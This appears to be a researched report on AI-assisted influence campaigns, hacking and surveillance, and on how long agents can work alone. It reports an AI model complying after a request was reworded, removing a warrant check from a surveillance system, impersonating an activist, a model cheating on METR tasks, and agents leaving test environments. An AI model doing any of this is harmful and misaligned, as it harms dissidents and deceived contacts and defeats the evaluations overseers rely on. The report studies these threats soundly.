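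These are predictions, and some of the effects could be good. People might rely more on professional journalism, or move to private groups with clearer rules and more context. But in those groups they would probably meet fewer people who disagree with them. A campaign that starts in a private group would also still have to convince outsiders that its supporters are real.

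## What have AI-run influence campaigns achieved so far?

Most of the evidence on real campaigns comes from the companies that shut them down, and it is less dramatic than the experimental results. Operators now use AI for almost every kind of office work in an influence operation, including writing contracts and grading staff, but most of the operations that companies have described reached few real people. Those that spread furthest used radio stations, news outlets and local employees to do it.

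### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely find out whether an operation changed anyone's mind, so they measure how far its material spread. Their usual tool is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

- One: the material stays in one community on one platform.
- Two: it appears on several platforms but stays in one community on each, or it reaches several communities on one platform.
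- Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Four: mainstream media carry it.
- Five: celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
- Six: it leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

In the bus fare example, the campaign would be Category One if its posts circulated only in one residents' group. It would reach Category Four if the city's newspaper repeated the agents' claims, and Category Six if the council cancelled the fare rise because of them.

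The scale measures spread, which can be very different from influence. A campaign can score highly because a newspaper repeats its claim, even if no reader believes it, while an impostor who wins someone over in a private chat scores very low. The scale also assumes that a campaign starts on social media and spreads outwards, so an operation that controls a radio station scores highly from its first broadcast.

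Companies don't apply the categories consistently either. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, although the company found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo's definitions seem to put it in Category Two. A one-category difference between two cases may therefore mean little.

### Ten operations compared

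Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, and its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two, and that the two October cases are the first the company has rated as high-impact.

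| Operation | What the AI did | What people did | Size | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Rewrote messages in batches of 50 | One person chose the topics, arguments and hashtags | One operator | One |
| Chinese posts about US technology policy | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | Chose the themes and ran the accounts | Two groups of ChatGPT accounts | One |
| French agency's fake news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | Chose the political line for each audience | About 70 sites and 8,913 articles | Two |
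| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Built the software and rewrote news | Set the targets and looked for customers | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Iranian exile group's shared agent | Impersonated an activist and produced content | Wrote standing instructions and reviewed content | At least four media staff | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | One person built the system and set the topics | 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
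| UAE-linked operation | Wrote UN testimony, reports and dossiers | One person supplied the mission and the targets | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| Iranian fake journalists | Helped produce and pitch articles | Ran the false identities | Almost 100 published articles | Four |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and contracts, and scored staff | A Russian-speaking coordinator directed a local station | Daily FM broadcasts | Four |
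| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Wrote internal reports and helped make fakes | Unwitting employees did original research | One research centre | Five |

Nothing in these ten cases suggests that more automation or more accounts led to wider reach, but the cases are few and companies chose which ones to publish, so they can't establish a general rule.

### Plenty of content, few readers

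Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Claude wrote some of their articles from scratch and rewrote real journalists' work for others, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The sites published in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The network's political slant appeared to depend on who was paying.

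The 8,913 articles average about 127 per site, a lot of work for a small newsroom. But most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience, so the articles might have drawn more response with more time.

The operator of the platform aimed at Malaysia put more effort into looking popular. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, which used Claude to combine data on voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies with a network of fake X accounts and a fake news site. The operator described the system as "military-grade" in its documents. Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's material reached real communities.

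One of the platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for a senior official's account, but the fake accounts had generated them, and Anthropic couldn't verify the figures. The campaign would have looked successful to a customer even if no voters had noticed it.

The Bangladeshi operator worked alone, using a custom program to request batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts from Claude. All of it favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator intended the material for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but could not identify everywhere the output went. It found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

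This system ran with little supervision, but that didn't make it a swarm. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the program changed its output in response to its audience.

In all three cases, AI made up for a shortage of writers, but the campaigns still lacked readers, as the Internet Research Agency had. The quality of the writing may not be the main problem. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI. A survey experiment in that study detected no loss of credibility.

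The Chinese operators described in OpenAI's June report tried to join an argument Americans were already having. They asked ChatGPT for comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, then posted them on X alongside links to real news stories. A second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no visible response.

OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it depends on data centres and because a connected network also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. A company under attack might be tempted to exaggerate the threat, so OpenAI's finding that the campaign reached almost nobody is more credible.

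### Small audiences that may matter

The exile group's operation came closest to the shared log described in earlier sections. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. Several workers used one AI agent platform, whose memory files held banned words, approved sources and the movement's doctrine. The agent could so keep producing content without someone directing each session, although a committee and a series of editors still reviewed the work.

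Across its cases, Anthropic found that central files like these let people produce matching material without coordinating or even knowing each other. Human teams can therefore already avoid some of the coordination work that a swarm is expected to save. A new worker can follow the same line as everyone else from the first day, without the supervisors that the Internet Research Agency needed.

The group also used the agent to impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, including people inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts and compiled profiles of people in Iran that included arrest histories.

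A Category Two rating is almost no help in judging the danger to those contacts. The survey experiments tested strangers, but this agent used a friendship that somebody else had built, which might make it far more persuasive. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agent changed anyone's views.

The UAE-linked operation had an even more select audience. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the operation was connected to UAE government officials. One person used Claude to write testimony about Sudan for two speakers to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. The same person built files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and ran a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one.

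Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. The overview refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study Anthropic says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. If the testimony was delivered, it could have mattered more than thousands of posts, because some of the listeners help decide how their governments respond to the war. The Breakout Scale would capture that influence only if it visibly changed policy.

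### Why established media carried material furthest

A radio station already has listeners, who may trust it because they have heard it for years, while a new account has to find followers and get a platform to show them its posts. If a foreign government supplies the script, the station's local name also hides where the message came from.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui. According to research by the project All Eyes on Wagner, cited by Anthropic, the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, graphics and posts. Telegram channels and local news outlets also spread the material.

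Claude also handled personnel work, drafting contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scoring employees' articles to help decide whom to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants. Naming them could have led security forces to act against them.

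Radio reaches people whom a swarm on social media can't. Schroeder and colleagues cite surveys in 38 African countries in which radio was the most widely used source of news. They also cite an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Material that starts online can still reach people who are offline if journalists, politicians or religious leaders repeat it.

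AI probably let one coordinator produce and manage more, but it can't explain the station's reach, because Wagner had set the station up five years before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many people heard the AI-written items or believed them.

Some items published by established outlets may reach few people. Anthropic also found four people using Claude to prepare copy for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. One post that Anthropic could match exactly had about 2,000 views on Telegram, while another person's captions and headlines appeared on television.

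OpenAI's only Category Five case, which it calls "Dark Clark", relied even more on people. Its Russian operators appear to have used an invented leader, Mia Clark, to control the Social Research Center, a research group in Latin America. The centre's employees did their research in good faith, and much of its published work was their own, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

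These operators ran the most successful operation that OpenAI has disrupted, but in most cases the company did not see them using its models to create campaign content. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. However, OpenAI can't see everything they did with other tools.

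The operation did spread some fakes. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Johnson writes that fact-checks and official denials like this one helped to justify the high rating. They are better evidence than the operators' reports, because operators have a reason to exaggerate to their boss. But a denial doesn't show how many residents believed the rumour, only that officials took it seriously.

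The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. These placements put the operation in Category Four. Even after editors published the articles, they often attracted few comments or reactions.

### AI as standard equipment

By August 2026, every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour described in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had used some form of generative AI. Some had only made profile pictures with it, while others had automated the production of text, images and video. Using AI therefore can't by itself explain why some networks had hundreds of times more followers than others.

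| Origin of the network | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers on Facebook | Followers on Instagram | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, for hire | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | None reported | 79,400 | None reported |
| Russia, posing as a think tank | 24 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

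The Israeli network is the clearest published example of AI producing a fake crowd. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in eight countries, and criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections. Groups of automated accounts replied to the main accounts' posts, using an AI model to write comments that fitted each one. The comments were meant to make the main accounts look popular so that the platform would show them to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

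The network had 248,000 Instagram followers, more than any other network Meta described. However, Meta doesn't say how many of those followers were real people or whether the AI comments attracted them. The comments served a simple, fixed purpose, so the network was more like a set of centrally managed personas than agents planning a campaign.

The Russian think tank, which called itself the International Burke Institute, had much more convincing personas. It used AI to create analysts and former officials who appeared in photographs and talking videos, and it placed research papers by invented authors on real academic sites. It spent about $16 on advertising per follower on Meta's platforms, while the network from France and Spain spent about 11 cents, partly because it attracted people with patriotic advertisements before showing them political posts.

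### Can agents already run the whole campaign?

The New York Times reported on 18 September 2026 that agents had handled every stage of the work in the campaigns it investigated. IntelEye, one company named in the investigation, denied the allegations. Meta had written in August that it had not yet seen wrongdoers use agents extensively at scale. In their October paper, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms.

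These findings are compatible if the software performed every task while people made the decisions. For example, agents could study an audience, write and publish posts, and count the replies, while a person chose the goal and approved each change of message.

Anthropic's cases fit this reading. Across them, AI planned, researched audiences, wrote, held conversations and managed staff, but people supplied the political aim in each case. The Kenyan operator had settled the message before asking Claude to make it sound spontaneous, and the exile group kept its committee. Most of these cases are hybrid operations or simple content production by the October paper's standards.

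Some operators may keep control of their campaigns by choice. In the same report, Anthropic describes hackers whose agents worked for hours with little supervision, so a lack of capable models can't be the only reason. A hacker's agent can test whether a password works, but a campaign's agents get no such clear feedback, and one badly judged post could embarrass the client.

The companies that sell influence also have a reason to exaggerate how independently their systems work, so a firm's description of its product is weak evidence of what its agents can do without help. This doesn't discredit the Times investigation.

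### Attention without persuasion

Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, summarizes the evidence fairly in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She argues that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

Influence campaigns may not aim to change opinions. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 false stories that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 had spread about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. They explain their method in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026). Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers measured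 what share of all X posts mentioning him also contained that word.

In the week after they appeared, the stories accounted for an average of 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X, up from close to zero before. This is a large effect on what people talked about, even if many of them didn't believe the stories. Linvill argues that such a shift in discussion can influence politicians, who may mistake what people are discussing for what they think.

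The 8% covers only one platform and probably includes critics as well as believers, because someone who debunks a story about Cartier jewellery must also use the word. The Russians also spread the stories mainly through human influencers with existing followers. The study shows what propaganda can achieve without a crowd of AI agents, and researchers can use it to test whether such a crowd would do better.

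### The November 2026 midterms

In mid-October, American officials feared that foreign governments would use AI to plan campaigns aimed at the midterm elections, but it was unclear whether any were doing so. Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia had been more aggressive online than China or Iran, according to people familiar with US intelligence.

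The best-documented attempts around the election were aimed partly at chatbots. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports that researchers found a coordinated network of fake local news sites across 14 states, which they believe was designed to make AI chatbots favour particular candidates. Such campaigns usually struggle to attract readers, but an article that no voter opens could still affect an election if a chatbot used it to answer thousands of questions.

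On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. A voter who distrusts an anonymous video might believe the same claim from a familiar AI assistant.

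Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they were using chatbots for election information, which limits how much such a tactic could have achieved. All these accounts also date from before polling day on 3 November, so they can't show whether any of the campaigns changed votes.

### The operations nobody has found

Every case here is one that somebody detected and chose to publish, so the known operations may differ systematically from the unknown ones. This selection bias could make the share of operations that reach a large public look either higher or lower than it is. Suppose 100 operations are active and only 10 reach a large public. If those 10 are also better hidden, investigators might catch one of them and 45 of the other 90. About 2% of the known operations would then have reached a large public, compared with 10% of all operations.

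But operations that reach many people may also attract investigators' attention. If investigators caught nine of the 10 successful operations and the same 45 others, 17% of the known cases would be successes. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth.

Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, so the published operations are probably more sophisticated than average. But Anthropic often sees an operation while its operators are still building it, and banning them early can make a promising campaign look like a failure.

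Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can see someone write a post with Claude, but has to rely on public information and what others share to learn what happens to it afterwards. A social media platform can see the published post but not how it was written. Operators also switch AI providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic had exposed and that involved an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. The Burke Institute appears in both Meta's August report and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), so adding the companies' cases together would count some operations twice.

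The largest gap probably concerns open-weight models, because someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for what its officials call "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models. Schroeder and colleagues note that small open-weight models on ordinary hardware can already make it cheaper and faster to produce short political posts, but know of no test of such models in a coordinated campaign outside the laboratory.

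Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such documents are better evidence of what a company was building than of whether its operations changed anyone's mind.

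## Can AI systems carry out large operations beyond messaging?

The best evidence that a few people using AI can now do what used to take a large staff comes from hacking and surveillance, although people still make the main decisions in both. AI agents are well suited to hacking because much of it consists of searching, copying and sorting on computers, and its results are easier to check than those of propaganda.

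### Break-ins with a small staff

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case that drew attention to such operations. Hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the agent automated 80–90% of the work, and that Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers breached only a small number of their targets.

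If the 80–90% figure measures labour, people did the other 10–20%, and the same staff could attack five to ten times as many organisations. This estimate assumes that the work left to people takes as long per target as before, and it doesn't account for how often the attacks succeed.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals, state-linked spies and a lone activist all working in much the same way.

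| Operation | People involved | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state-linked espionage | At least one Russian-speaking operator | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | Several operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective | Number not given | Login data from more than 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours |
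| Russian-speaking extortionist | Number not given | About 30 AI companies in about four days |
| French-speaking activist | One | 42 organisations, at least 14 of them breached |

The Changsha group's agents were organised much like the teams in the simulations. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. Notes on the targets carried over from one session to the next, and some of the research continued while the operators were away. Although Anthropic calls these agents a swarm, they don't fit the definition of a malicious AI swarm because they had no personas and weren't trying to persuade the public.

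Anthropic describes this group as having more than two members, two of whom were students. CyberScoop's news article *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* made the group sound smaller than it was by attributing part of the group's work to two undergraduates.

The French-speaking activist did the most with the fewest people, attacking political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The stolen data included records on party donors and members. The activist also built a service that let visitors search by name for people connected with a political movement.

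Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. This is its investigators' judgement, and they had no comparison group of similar hackers working without AI. Most of the figures are also for targets rather than successes. The extortionist who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and none of them worked.

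AI agents that usually fail are still useful to hackers, though, if they make it cheap to attack many targets. If each attack has a 10% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, someone who attacks 30 organisations has a 96% chance of breaching at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰).

### The decisions people keep

One caveat to Anthropic's findings is that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose the targets, reviewed what the agents brought back and decided how to make money from it. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes them as overseers rather than hands-on operators. In the Russian case, the operator mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.

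Agents did some routine work on their own. The Changsha group had 13 agents that collected public material, including American military documents, on a fixed schedule, but a person had decided what was worth collecting.

The other caveat is that a more autonomous operation isn't necessarily more severe. In several of the most serious breaches in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step. Autonomy instead lowers the cost of an attack. Suppose a break-in takes $10,000 of skilled labour and brings in $4,000 on average, so criminals have no financial reason to attempt it. If agents cut the labour to $1,000, the same break-in makes a profit of $3,000. Automation may therefore increase the risk more for small organisations that were never worth attacking than for the ministries and banks that hackers already wanted to reach.

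AI agents have also left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers one such incident.

### Surveillance with fewer analysts

Surveillance agencies have long had more material than their staff could read. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit covering religious affairs, which once had many teams of analysts, is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

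Anthropic's account of what appears to be the same unit describes one operator running four lines of work at once. Claude turned sources in several languages into Chinese-language files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The files followed templates that included a space for anything officials could use as leverage over the person.

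Anthropic doesn't give the number of analysts before or after the change, so nobody can calculate how much labour the unit saved. Many of the thousands of investigations a month may also be shallow or wrong. Still, a security service might accept mediocre files on people it would otherwise have ignored.

An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A person spending 30 seconds on each tweet would need about 1,300 hours to read them all, or roughly eight months of full-time work.

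In Mali, AI replaced engineers as well as analysts. A single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks. The system can compile a file on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a step that required a warrant before the system compiled a file.

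Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system was already running on the government's own computers with other models, so the ban didn't stop it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company has also seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards hindered them (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

Klein argues that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support him on which groups are targeted, since most of the targets were dissidents, minorities and exiles whom these governments already watched. But cheaper surveillance can reach more people within those groups. In one Chinese case, a police academy student used Claude to name ten private citizens for what the security services call "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of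 their movements.

Claude was inconsistent in what it refused. It turned down the student's first request but complied after the student reworded it. It also refused the Iranian operators' explicit requests to profile people, but often helped them build software for the same purpose. A request to write a piece of code may look harmless if the model has no information about what the finished program is for.

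### Recruiting informants

Finding an informant is harder than compiling a file, because somebody has to agree to help. Anthropic describes an operator who worked in Chinese, spoke no Arabic, and wanted information about Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. China treats these fighters' units as terrorist groups.

Claude sorted through messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and profiled people who might be easier to recruit because they had money trouble or were separated from their families. It then wrote to people in Syria in their own dialect and translated their replies as they came in. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the messages were convincing. The operator offered payment for reports on the units.

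Over several days, the operator had Claude interpret conversations in Syrian Arabic and do the research and quality control. Such conversations would once have required a fluent speaker, probably with some knowledge of the war. Claude refused some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation and one to create false identities on a large scale.

Anthropic doesn't report that anyone accepted the offer. Anyone who did would need to be paid, and would probably need to meet or speak to someone they trusted. Anthropic suspects that Claude was preparing the results for a human case officer, who would have taken over at that point.

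The plan also depended on Chinese security services. The operator looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Only the security services could put pressure on those relatives, since no chatbot has that power. Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for those services.

### Agents in science and daily life

Scientific research provides a lawful example of a large operation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, the largest team in publicised scientific work, had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. If all the agents worked throughout, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years of one person's working time, though an agent's hour isn't equivalent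 to a biologist's. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did.

The announcement led to a dispute over credit. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

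Mestre's explanation affects how much credit the agents deserve. Searching a database is easy to divide among 950 agents, but someone must first decide which database to search and what would count as a discovery. If people made those decisions, the agents did a large amount of searching but not the work that scientists usually get credit for.

One agent can also manage others in software. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a hands-on account by writers who had early access to the OpenAI model, describes the model directing other agents, checking their work and deploying whole software systems. The writers put its cost at under $6 an hour. Their account is based on trying out a new product rather than on a controlled test, but it fits the way hackers use agents.

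The public can now use agents too. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can browse the web without being asked, send emails and buy things through accounts that a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

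Millions of personal agents each work for a different person, so they don't form a coordinated group. But each has a real person's email address, contacts and bank card, which an agent behind an invented persona has to fake or steal.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides the best-known measure of how much an agent can do on its own. It gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert would take over each. It then fits a curve to the results:

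chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and b describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon", h, is the human completion time at which the agent has an even chance of finishing the task, where t ÷ h equals one.

The horizon has grown quickly over the past year, but the estimates have become less precise.

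| When | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | From 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating |
| November 2026 | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The figure for late 2025 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The same model's horizon was only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, so requiring more reliability shortened the horizon by more than 90%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide range for Opus 4.6 partly to a shortage of long tasks in METR's tests. The June result was even harder to interpret because, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6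 Sol cheated on some tasks and METR did not consider any of the resulting figures robust.

METR added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

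Independent checks support the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

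Doublings may not all represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish tasks within their ability several times faster than people. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unsupervised for a week. Work that is easy to split up also doesn't count as one long task, so METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

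By that standard, writing a thousand posts and searching a database with 950 agents are both short tasks, so an operation can be very large without needing a long time horizon. The horizon matters more when each step depends on earlier ones, as when a campaign has to build on months of decisions.

### Messier work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Office work is rarely like that, and agents do worse at it. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave models some of its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to staff. In October 2026, the best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later test of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard expected of an employee,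 as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design AI tests that its researchers could use. Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough, but that Claude Opus 5.5 came close, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard.

The gap looks much larger in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolating from METR's chart would have predicted roughly nine hours and six hours. METR did not measure those longer horizons, and Naam is an investor arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees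 than on METR's original tasks, so there is little doubt about the direction of the gap.

Running a campaign involves a lot of this messier work, such as judging whether a slogan will offend its intended audience or whether a new contact is really a journalist. An agent can be excellent at searching a million records but poor at deciding which of them would embarrass a minister.

### What a group of agents still lacks

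Agents have no bodies, so they can't carry a placard, meet an informant or repair a radio transmitter, but they can ask or pay people to do such things. The Internet Research Agency got Americans to build props and attend rallies without meeting most of them, and an agent could send the same messages. An operation that depends on people still needs their cooperation, though, and they can refuse, ask questions or go to the police.

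Agents also have no legal standing. They can draft a contract, as Claude did for the radio station in Bangui, but a person or an organisation has to sign it. A person or an organisation also has to open a bank account, rent an office or register a political party. A personal agent avoids this limit by acting in its user's name, which leaves the user answerable for what it does. Criminals can use stolen accounts instead, though the owners or account providers may close them.

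Trust takes longer to acquire. Operators can borrow it, as the Iranian exile group and the Russian front organisation in Latin America did, but they risk losing all of it if someone discovers the deception. An agent with a new persona would have to earn trust itself.

Steady reliability may be the hardest thing to supply from outside. A hacker can fail against 28 of 42 targets and still count the campaign a success, but a single bad mistake can expose a covert operation that depends on one persona or front organisation. If an agent avoids such mistakes on 99% of days, it has only a 16% chance of getting through six months without one (0.99¹⁸⁰). At 99.9%, the chance rises to 84%. A supervisor who catches most of the errors could make up much of the difference, so operators have a practical reason to keep people involved even when agents can do nearly all of the work.

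## Why is this capability a policy concern?

Governments and researchers worry about this capability even though most of the AI-assisted influence campaigns that companies have caught reached few people. Their broader concern is that AI can replace a growing share of the people needed for large political and coercive projects, such as propaganda campaigns, secret police forces and coups. Such projects have needed many willing people, who cost money and can refuse, leak or defect, and this restrains whoever leads them. If this reasoning is right, a small group can do more than it could before, with less chance that anyone will stop it.

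The argument would apply even if chatbots weren't unusually persuasive, and even to a security service that never tried to change anyone's mind. But any of its premises could be false, and each holds better for some projects than others.

### How far leaders depend on willing people

The need for many people is clearest in coercion. By 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people and used even more informants to watch a country of about 16 million. Other large tasks have never needed many people. When the US government consulted the public in 2017 about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, one 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*.

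People whom a leader needs can also refuse to carry out orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and sent the troops anyway. A government can replace one reluctant general much more easily than thousands of reluctant soldiers.

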